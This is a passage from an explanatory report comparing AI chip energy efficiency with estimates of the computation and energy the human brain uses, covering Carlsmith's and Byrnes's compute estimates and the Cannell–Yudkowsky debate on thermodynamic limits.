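That remainder understates how much the hardware improved. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's matrix units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, because it expects AI developers to abandon the longer formats. A fairer comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic, which both chips support. Rubin does 2.7 to 3.4 times as many 8-bit FLOP per joule as the H100. Some of that gain comes from a newer, nominally 3-nanometre manufacturing process, and some from the wider units, which share their control circuits among more operations.

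The efficiency of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) is less certain, because sources disagree about how much power they use. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts Ironwood, which became available in late 2025, at about 600 watts and 4.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits, or 7.7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. That is almost as efficient as Rubin. But XPU.pub reports that Ironwood needs about as much power as Blackwell, which would halve its efficiency.

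*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) claims that Google's next two chips deliver up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. These chips add 4-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of the matrix units in the training version. If Google compared 4-bit work on the new chips with 8-bit work on Ironwood, the change of format could explain the whole improvement.

All these figures come from specifications. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports efficiency gains in every generation, but it too divides peak speed by rated power, and it acknowledges that measurements of real workloads would be better. Such measurements exist for smaller chips. *DEEP-GAP* (2026) measured the power that two generations of Nvidia chips drew while processing images. The newer generation did substantially more work per watt, and 8-bit arithmetic was the most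 efficient on both.

*Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) tested ten graphics chips on data from particle collisions. The fastest, a Blackwell card, processed 476 events per joule but ranked fourth in efficiency. Two older cards processed 237 and 324 events per joule, so the Blackwell card was 1.5 to 2 times as efficient as they were, on a task that gains nothing from 4-bit matrix units.

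A whole data centre does less computation per joule than its chips do. Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site lists 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip, and the site as a whole would deliver 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Depending on the chips' power setting, this leaves only 200 to 700 watts per chip for other processors, networks and cooling. The specification looks optimistic, since Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the chips' share of power in AI data centres at about 40 per cent.

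Useful output per joule can still grow faster than FLOP per joule. Nvidia projects that a rack of Rubin chips will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a rack of Blackwell chips running the same large language model. Rubin delivers only about twice as many 4-bit FLOP per joule as Blackwell, so most of the projected gain would have to come from other improvements. Faster memory is one likely source, because Rubin's memory moves at least 2.4 times as much data per second as Blackwell's. Nvidia notes that its projection may change.

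### How many years of improvement are left

Computers have become roughly a quadrillion times more energy-efficient since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in 1946. According to studies cited by Ho and colleagues, efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) estimated that computers used only 100 to 10,000 times as much energy per operation as a thermodynamic limit of about k_B T, and argued that progress must soon slow.

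Efficiency gains in AI chips have not slowed much so far. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips doubled every two years, and in 2026 Epoch AI still puts the rate at roughly 40 per cent a year. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit efficiency rose by 28 to 36 per cent a year, which fits this trend fairly well.

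If efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, Rubin's successors would reach the 4-bit ceiling in 16 or 17 years, around 2042. If the ceiling is five times higher or lower than Ho and colleagues' central figure, they would reach it about five years later or earlier. If efficiency doubles only every 2.7 years, reaching the central figure would take 21 or 22 years.

These dates are probably too early, because the easiest source of gains, lower numerical precision, is running out. Nvidia has already gone from 16 bits to 4, which leaves only two more halvings, to 2 bits and then 1. Without further cuts in precision, efficiency could improve at a rate closer to Nvidia's record at 16 bits, which is at most 12 per cent a year. At that rate the remaining factor of 130 would take more than 40 years. The 16-bit record is a pessimistic guide, since Nvidia chose not to devote more transistors to 16-bit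 arithmetic, but it shows how much the forecast depends on where past gains came from.

### Evidence for hardware outside CMOS

Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies only to digital chips that keep memory separate from logic, represent data as electric charge and lose the energy of each switch as heat. They exclude analogue and optical computing, spin-based devices, computing inside memory, carbon nanotube wires and the adiabatic circuits used in reversible computing. Several of these technologies are meant to reduce the largest energy losses in their model. Light can carry data without charging a wire, for example, and a chip that computes inside its memory doesn't have to fetch its parameters.

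Optical hardware is already used commercially to move data. Google's TPU v4 introduced optical switching between chips, and Chu and colleagues describe a new Nvidia network switch with 32 components that convert electrical signals to light inside the chip's package. They expect a version with separate plug-in converters to be more common. In both cases the arithmetic still happens in CMOS.

Optical arithmetic is at a much earlier stage. In *Optical Transformers* (2023), Anderson, Ma and colleagues ran some of a language model's operations on a small optical prototype and showed that the model could tolerate the noise. They also projected a hundredfold energy advantage for the largest models of the time, but the projection assumed large, well-engineered optical machines that nobody had built.

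Analogue computing inside memory has produced working chips. *An analog-AI chip for speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio et al., 2023) describes an IBM chip that stores a neural network's parameters in 35 million memory cells and multiplies by them in place. Its reported efficiency was up to 12.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, several times better than the H100's 8-bit rating but about the same as Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit rating two years later. The comparison is loose because analogue operations have no exact bit length.

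## How much computation human-level thinking needs

The human brain is the only proven example of human-level thinking, so most estimates start from it. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for one brain-equivalent matches the central estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task the brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and used four methods, giving the most weight to the "mechanistic method", which counts the signals inside the brain.

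### Counting the brain's signals

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. Each sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre that branches to thousands of synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and that neuron fires its own spike if the voltage passes a threshold. Carlsmith assumes that a process inside a cell matters for thinking only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. On that assumption, a computer model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

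His estimate for the synapses multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

Joseph Carlsmith puts the number of synapses in the human brain at 10^14 to 10^15, the average rate at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and the computation at 1 to 100 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse. Multiplying the lowest values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the highest gives 10^17.

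Many earlier estimates used much higher spike rates, often around 100 per second. Carlsmith prefers the lower rate because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average 0.16 spikes per second, and that 1.8 per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but they may over-represent the most active cells. If the true average were 10 per second, the top of the range would rise to 10^18 FLOP/s.

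One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike only adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. The upper value of 100 allows for details such as how the spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allots 40 FLOP to that rise and fall. Both values assume that the computer can skip a synapse when no spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, each of which could take several FLOP.

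### Firing, dendrites and learning

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to check every neuron every millisecond, so this can take as much computation as the synapses do. The table shows how the total depends on the detail of the neuron model.

| Neuron model | FLOP per time step | Time step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
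|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of electrical currents in the cell | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network trained to imitate one detailed neuron | 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |
| Detailed physical model of one neuron | 10^10 | uncertain | 10^24 (very rough) |

Carlsmith uses 10^17 as his upper figure because he thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model already contains more detail than thinking requires. Simpler models have predicted the spikes of real neurons fairly well in some experiments, though many of those used cells in a dish. Artificial neural networks also perform complicated tasks with much simpler units.

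The main evidence for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways before the signals reach the cell body. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large an artificial network had to be to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

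Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence. A smaller network might also work, and Beniaguev's had to match voltages and individual spikes very precisely, which thinking may not require. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system usefully performs. For example, forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though nobody could use the hurricane for the supercomputer's other computations.

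Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much they can compute. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP each, and then applies a nonlinear operation that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each do this with 100 of the inputs, and the cell body then does the same with the ten results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP.

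This example assumes that all the inputs are active at once. At one spike per second each, 1,000 synapses deliver only about one spike per millisecond, so the branches could take much more computation than the synapses. But even if every neuron had 100 branches, each using 10 FLOP every millisecond, the whole brain would need about 10^17 FLOP/s, which is still within Carlsmith's range.

Learning adds to the total because it changes the strength of synapses. Simple learning rules take about 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and the standard method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation a network needs. Slower changes add little. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small spines where many synapses sit appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, though he considers this one of his largest uncertainties because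 nobody knows how the brain learns.

The brain also uses other signals, such as neuropeptides, molecules that spread between cells. These signals are generally slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. A neuron may fire several hundred times before it releases one packet of neuropeptides. Carlsmith therefore expects these signals to add little to the total computation, and he keeps 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s as his range for the whole brain.

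### Scaling up from vision

Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, at least roughly, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, performs the equivalent of 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. This gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

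Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement and adapts to different lighting. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary of his study, Carlsmith (2020) reports that deep networks that predict the retina's output use about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He treats this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because the networks may use far more computation than the retina's task requires.

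His other starting point is the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. Carlsmith then makes three assumptions for his middle estimate:

1. Matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s.
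2. The visual cortex devotes 1 per cent of its capacity to this kind of task.
3. The visual cortex contains 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain.

Dividing 10^12 by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. With more extreme assumptions, the result ranges from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his figures for the first two steps "very made-up", so the agreement with his main range supports that range only mildly.

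### Energy and communication

The limit method applies the Landauer limit to the brain's power use of about 20 watts, which at body temperature can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. A computer that erased bits at that rate could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s if it erased only the bits that an 8-bit operation must discard, or about 10^19 FLOP/s if it used today's multiplier circuits.

Carlsmith doesn't regard these figures as strict upper bounds on what a computer needs to match the brain. The brain need not perform anything like a FLOP, and a very complicated computation can in theory erase very few bits. Still, several but not all of the experts he asked were quite confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP per second than the number of bits the brain could erase per second.

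The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain moves information no better than a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017 that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts estimated how often signals cross connections in the brain and compared this with eight supercomputers on a similar measure. Those machines performed 500 to 600 FLOP for each connection crossed, which implies 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith only sketched this method and did not check either estimate.

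| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting signals | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up Moravec's retina estimate | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up deep networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Landauer limit at 20 watts | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, Christiano | 10^14 or less |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

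### How much the estimate could be wrong

Carlsmith concludes that, more likely than not, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he sees a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He warns that the experts he found may lean towards low figures.

Neuroscience gives good reason for caution, though more about how hard it is to find the right software than about how many FLOP it would use. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor and could not work out how it processes information, even though they could observe everything in it. Computing power was not the main obstacle in either case.

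Uncertainty about how much computation a human-level mind needs matters more for how many AIs could run than for whether one is possible. At today's efficiency, a mind that needs 10^21 FLOP/s would use 100 megawatts, compared with 100 watts for one that needs 10^15, so a gigawatt would run only ten human-level minds rather than ten million. Even if chips reached the CMOS ceiling for 8-bit arithmetic, a gigawatt would run only about 1,200 minds at the higher requirement. An AI that relied on huge numbers of copies would need far more power in that case, but a single human-level AI would still be well within reach.

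### The case that a gaming PC is enough

Steven Byrnes argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the larger number seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and from repeated rounding up. He also thinks the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 spikes per second than to 1, and that one FLOP per spike is enough. He finds plausible a model in which synapses and dendrites mostly perform simple AND and OR operations. His changes lower the range to 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

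Byrnes expects good software to need even less than his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s. Imitating the brain exactly would waste computation, as it does with the Super Nintendo, and a programmer who understood how the brain thinks would not have to copy its neurons. He guesses that this could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, but he doesn't justify the number. His figure doesn't depend on that reduction, so he calls it a very conservative upper bound.

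The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so Byrnes gives 75 per cent odds that one PC with this card could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gives 85 per cent odds that a high-end PC sold in 2033 could do so at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both forecasts allow about three years for improving the software after researchers learn how to build such an AI. He worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with a thousand times more computation.

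Others expect even lower requirements. Byrnes quotes Christiano's suggestion that an intelligence no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, might do science much better than people, whose brains did not evolve for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if human researchers got human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995 after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work.

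Byrnes knows of no written argument for Yudkowsky's claim. A 1995 home computer performed very roughly 10^8 operations per second, one ten-millionth of a brain-equivalent. It typically had 16 megabytes of memory or less, so Byrnes's objection that a 286 could not hold enough knowledge applies to it too. The claim could still be true, but no existing system comes close to demonstrating it.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a much higher figure. When Byrnes wrote in 2023, the median of their 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects that many of them assumed no major improvement in software. Their question also used a weaker standard for human-level AI than his, and a very large, inefficient language model might meet it. At today's efficiency, 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s takes about 30 kilowatts, so even by this estimate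 a small company could run a human-level AI.

### Memory and sparse connections

FLOP/s measure only arithmetic, and a computer also needs enough memory to hold what the AI knows. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult has learned no more than about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. He reasoned as follows:

1. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could probably be compressed to 100 gigabytes.
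2. It knows perhaps 100 times as much as any person about the subjects it covers, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip, so a person's knowledge of them takes about 1 gigabyte.
3. That knowledge occupies about a tenth of the cortex, which makes 10 gigabytes for the whole.

Ten gigabytes is only one bit for every thousand synapses. Byrnes suggests that the brain needs so many synapses because they also do the calculating, so a single fact may involve many of them. As a check, he notes that a person who learned 100 bits every second for 25 years would store 10 gigabytes.

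In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He kept his odds for the gaming PC, but the correction weakens his case. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for the old estimate but not for the upper end of the new one. It can also read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, but 100 gigabytes only ten times. Byrnes replies that most of a person's knowledge is unused at any moment, so a program would rarely have to read all of it.

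Critics object that the amount of useful knowledge is the wrong measure. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, an engineer multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection, which gives 68 terabytes. Storing that much would take about 850 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost about $25 million at the $30,000 per chip that Ho and colleagues give. An AI company could afford that, but a gaming PC could not hold the data. Many copies of an AI could share one set of stored parameters, as users of a language model do now, unless each copy learned different things.

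Another critic argued that graphics chips are badly suited to the brain's sparse connections. Most pairs of neurons share no synapse, and most synapses are idle at any given moment, but graphics chips reach full speed only when they process large blocks of numbers together. The critic calculated that such a chip would need 10^17 FLOP/s to process 10^15 connections, mostly zeros, 100 times a second. Memory would also be a bottleneck, because reading one byte for each of 10^14 active connections per second would take 100 RTX 4090 cards.

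Byrnes answers that an AI doesn't need to copy the brain's wiring, and offers GPT-3 as evidence. He compares 0.3 seconds of human thought with one forward and one backward pass through the model, which together take about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of the cortex handles language and concepts, those 0.3 seconds take 3 × 10^12 FLOP, ten times as much. The critic replies that the two figures are equal within the uncertainty, and that the brain learns from far less text.

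This reply is reasonable, since nobody knows how much of a human thought one pass through GPT-3 replaces. But even if human-level AI needs 100 gaming cards, as the critic estimates, many companies and universities could still run it. The dispute mainly affects whether individuals could run one at home.

### What running language models show

A language model with 49 billion active parameters, such as Mistral Large 4 of October 2026, needs about 10^11 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens a second, it uses about 10^13 FLOP/s, which is a hundredth of a brain-equivalent and at the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

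Boaz Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, notes that people speak about 200 tokens a minute, or just over 3 a second. Since people also think without speaking, and a model may have to try several answers and choose the best, he estimates that imitating a person would take 10^5 to 10^6 tokens an hour. That is 28 to 280 tokens a second, so 100 tokens a second is a reasonable allowance.

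Language models that run on no more than 10^13 FLOP/s can write fluent prose and working computer code and answer questions on a huge range of subjects. A good deal of educated work therefore needs no more computation than that. This is direct evidence from working machines and doesn't depend on how neurons work.

10^13 FLOP/s may not be enough for everything a person can do. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, while people keep learning from their work. Byrnes thinks people's main advantage is their ability to work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, and he considers continued learning essential for human-level AI. Barak worried about reliability, because a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 20 steps without an error only about a third of the time. He was writing about the models of 2022, and newer ones can handle much longer tasks.

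Nobody knows how much computation the missing abilities would take. Some may depend on better training or software and need hardly any more computation. If the missing abilities multiplied the requirement by 100, the total would be 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure. The evidence from language models therefore makes his estimate more believable, but it can't confirm the estimate until the models can do everything a person can.

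### A lifetime of learning and the training of an AI

A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over the same period. This lifetime total is the human counterpart of training compute, since people learn throughout their lives.

Developers have already trained AI models with similar amounts of computation. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimates that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of a human lifetime's computation. Ho and colleagues' comparison implies about 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, or ten lifetimes' worth. Neither model learned as much from its data as a person does. The same commenter estimates that GPT-3 trained on nearly a thousand times as much language as a person encounters.

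The gap widens as models grow, because larger models also need more data. Barak points out that a model 100 times larger therefore takes about 10,000 times as much computation to train. A model that used a full brain-equivalent to write 100 tokens a second would have 5 trillion active parameters, 30 to 50 times as many as GPT-3. By Barak's rule, training it would take between 2 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or several hundred human lifetimes of brain computation. A gigawatt data centre running at its ideal speed of 10^22 FLOP/s could do this within a day, though a real one would take much longer.

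One possible explanation for the gap is that evolution did part of the training. A newborn's brain has a structure that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and the 10^24 FLOP figure doesn't include that evolution. Byrnes doubts that this matters much, because he thinks a small team of programmers could find the important features of the brain's design by trial and error.

Carl Shulman offers another explanation, which Byrnes added to his essay in 2023. A human-sized brain might learn best over millions of years, as a very large language model learns best from a vast amount of text, but early humans died long before that. Byrnes thinks this is at most partly right. He doubts that the brain's memory is large enough to benefit from so much learning, and notes that people often stop improving at a skill well before they die.

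If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person and needed only Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s, 20 years of experience would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Two dozen RTX 4090 cards could perform that many operations in a year.

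## What the brain's energy use shows

Physiologists can work out the brain's power use from the glucose and oxygen it consumes, so the figure doesn't depend on assumptions about what neurons compute, as every estimate of the brain's FLOP/s does. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review of neuroscience and AI, gives the usual figure of about 20 watts, and *Information Thermodynamics* gives a range of 10 to 20 watts. The brain therefore shows that physics allows human-level thought at about 20 watts, even if nobody knows how to build another device that achieves it.

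### If machines only equalled the brain

Suppose engineers could match the brain's energy efficiency but never beat it. A site that supplies one gigawatt could then run

10^9 W ÷ 20 W = 5 × 10^7,

or 50 million human-level minds. Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. At 20 watts each, that would run about 2.8 billion minds, a third of the world's population.

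These figures assume that all the power goes into thinking. If only 40 per cent reached the chips, which is Epoch AI's estimate for AI data centres, a gigawatt would run 20 million minds and the world's data centres would run 1.1 billion. The figures also leave out the energy used by the rest of the body. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that the brain takes 20 per cent of the body's energy, so a whole person uses about 100 watts. At 100 watts per mind, a gigawatt would still run 10 million minds.

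Learning takes little energy either. In 20 years a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $350 at 10 cents each.

*The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution* (2016) points out that sunlight limits how fast a civilisation can compute if it stays on the Earth's surface and uses no other energy. But the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 8.5 × 10^15 brains at 20 watts each, about a million for every person alive.

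### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) is the most detailed argument that machines cannot do much better than the brain. Cannell adds up the minimum energy the brain's wires and synapses could use, then compares the total with the 10 watts he thinks the brain consumes.

A reliable bit takes more energy than the Landauer limit, which is about 0.018 eV at room temperature (1 electron-volt, or eV, is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). A switch that uses 0.1 eV fails about once in 100 operations, and one that uses 1 eV fails about once in 10^25.

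For the wires, Cannell imagines a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies. He assumes that a signal loses one bit energy in every tile it crosses. At 1 eV per tile, this comes to about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre. With lower voltages and complex error correction it could fall to 10 femtojoules. Real chips use about as much, which he takes as support for the model. The brain has about a billion metres of nerve fibre, or 10^18 nanometres, and he assumes an average of 10 bits per second along it:

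10^18 nm × 10 bits/s × 10^-19 J = 1 watt.

The synapses need a different calculation, because Cannell thinks each one performs something like an analogue multiplication. An analogue device represents a number by how many charge carriers, such as electrons or ions, move through it. Random variation in that count grows with its square root. To tell 256 levels apart, which is 8-bit precision, the device therefore needs about 256², or 65,000, carriers. Cannell allows 100,000 because the carriers themselves are unreliable. At 0.1 eV each, one multiplication takes

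10^5 × 0.1 eV = 10^4 eV ≈ 1.6 × 10^-15 joules.

At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second, the synapses would need between 0.16 and 1.6 watts. Including the wires brings the minimum to one to three watts. *Brain Efficiency* therefore puts the brain within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. As a check, Cannell notes that about 100,000 ions cross the membrane when a typical synapse passes on a signal.

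The result depends heavily on the assumed precision, because each bit removed cuts the number of carriers needed by a factor of four. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. At that precision, 1/64 as many carriers would be enough. He replies, reasonably, that the most precise synapses dominate the average, but then the conclusion depends on the few synapses that are hardest to measure.

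The qualifier "for its size" also matters, because a smaller brain would have shorter wires and lose less energy in them. Cannell thinks the brain's radius is probably about 10 times larger than necessary, and he accepts that the brain is a few orders of magnitude from the limit for a machine of any size. He argues that heat prevents it from shrinking. By his calculation, a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it could lose heat only by radiation.

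However, blood cools the brain and air or liquid cools a chip, so neither loses heat mainly by radiation. A commenter on Cannell's essay calculated that water rushing through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts of heat. Cannell answers that he meant the temperature without active cooling. That temperature may help explain why evolution left the brain as large as it is, but engineers can build better cooling systems.

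### How many bits a synapse is worth

Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the brain much further from the limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* quotes Cannell as saying that Yudkowsky puts the gap at about six orders of magnitude. In comments that the physics writer spxtr collected, Yudkowsky explains that when one spike crosses a synapse, about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry the signal across the gap and thousands of ions flood through the membrane. The cell then has to pump the molecules back and the ions out. Each of these steps loses energy irreversibly, so Yudkowsky doesn't see how the brain could be within even three orders of magnitude of the best possible efficiency.

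Cannell replies that a synapse, besides passing on a bit, stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by that strength and adjusts it during learning. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a discussion thread from 2023, he estimates that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same. Yudkowsky answers that none of this explains why the job needs 10,000 molecules.

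Data on synapses show why their estimates are so far apart. According to *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), a synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP per second. ATP supplies energy inside cells, and each molecule releases about 8 × 10^-20 joules. At Cannell's average rate of one synaptic event every two seconds, each event uses about 3.5 × 10^-14 joules. The table compares this with four minimums.

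| What one synaptic event is worth | Minimum energy | Actual energy ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 12,000,000 |
| An 8-bit digital multiplication at the Landauer limit | 5 × 10^-20 J | 700,000 |
| Two 8-bit FLOP at Ho and colleagues' CMOS ceiling | 1.7 × 10^-15 J | 20 |
| Cannell's 8-bit analogue multiplication | 1.6 × 10^-15 J | 20 |

The brain is almost six orders of magnitude from the limit if we use the second minimum, as Yudkowsky says, and a little over one order away if we use the fourth, roughly as Cannell says. They can agree on how much energy a synapse uses and still disagree by a factor of more than 10,000, because they assume different minimum energies for the same work.

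The second minimum comes from the rebuttal by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil. Cannell's multiplication takes thousands of electron-volts because it is analogue, but physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue. A digital multiplication has to discard at most 16 bits of input, which takes about 0.32 eV. DaemonicSigil also rejects counting the extra energy for reliability, because an ideal machine could recover it.

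Cannell answers that brains and ordinary chips don't recover that energy, and that he meant ordinary, irreversible computers. When another commenter complained that this qualification was often missing, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". DaemonicSigil later worked through the physics and concluded that even reliable erasure can take only about k_B T of energy, so the roughly fifty times larger figure is not a universal limit.

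So the rebuttal is right about thermodynamics, but Cannell has a better case about what people can build with known technology. His minimum energy for a synaptic event is almost equal to the energy of two FLOP at the CMOS ceiling, which Ho and colleagues calculated in a completely different way.

### The limit for the circuit or for the task

Even a perfect estimate of the energy a synapse needs would not settle whether thinking needs all of the brain's synapses. One commenter in the prize thread compared the brain to a container of gas. If simulating the gas takes 10^15 FLOP/s and no shortcut exists, the gas particles are still not performing 10^15 FLOP/s of useful computation. The commenter argued that Cannell may similarly have shown how much energy it takes to reproduce the brain's synapses, but not that human thought requires them.

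Cannell calls this a question about software. He thinks the brain's hardware should be judged separately from its software, just as a graphics chip has a certain speed even if a student's program wastes most of it. He also believes the brain's software is good, because artificial neural networks became more capable as they came to resemble the brain. He admits this part of his argument is "softer and less quantitative".

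The distinction is easy to see in arithmetic, where Cannell himself accepts that the brain is probably inefficient. A person who takes a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers uses about 1,200 joules of brain energy. That is about 300 trillion times the 3.7 picojoules that a 32-bit multiplication took on the older chips Horowitz described. Even if every synapse in that person's head worked close to its physical limit, the brain would still be very inefficient at arithmetic.

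Multiplication is an unfair test, since people did not evolve to do it. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* offered John von Neumann as a better example, because his brain presumably used about as much power as anyone else's but produced far more mathematics. Cannell doubts that the difference was orders of magnitude. But no physical argument in the debate sets a minimum energy for proving a theorem or planning a project, so Cannell's limit applies to brain-like circuits, not the tasks they perform.

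### Do wires have a minimum loss?

The prize thread began when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who admired Cannell's analysis but could not judge the physics, offered money for serious attempts to check it. Much of the argument was about wires, and Steven Byrnes, who had worked on electronics, rejected the idea that sending a signal must use energy for every nanometre it travels.

Byrnes considers a wire 100 micrometres long in which the voltage at one end rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. Electrical signals travel so fast that the voltage rises along the whole wire together. No part of the wire holds an old bit that the next bit has to overwrite, so Landauer's argument doesn't apply to each tile of the wire. Byrnes would calculate the energy lost from the wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance, as electrical engineers normally do.

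spxtr tested the bound on a real product, a stiff coaxial cable 100 metres long. If one watt of signal goes in at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts come out, and the cable turns the other 906 into heat. Even so, it could in theory carry about 160 billion bits per second above the thermal noise. The loss is then

0.906 W ÷ (1.6 × 10^11 bits/s × 10^5 mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre,

which is more than 100 times below Cannell's lower figure of 10 femtojoules. A thick cable is nothing like the wiring on a chip, but a law of thermodynamics would apply to both.

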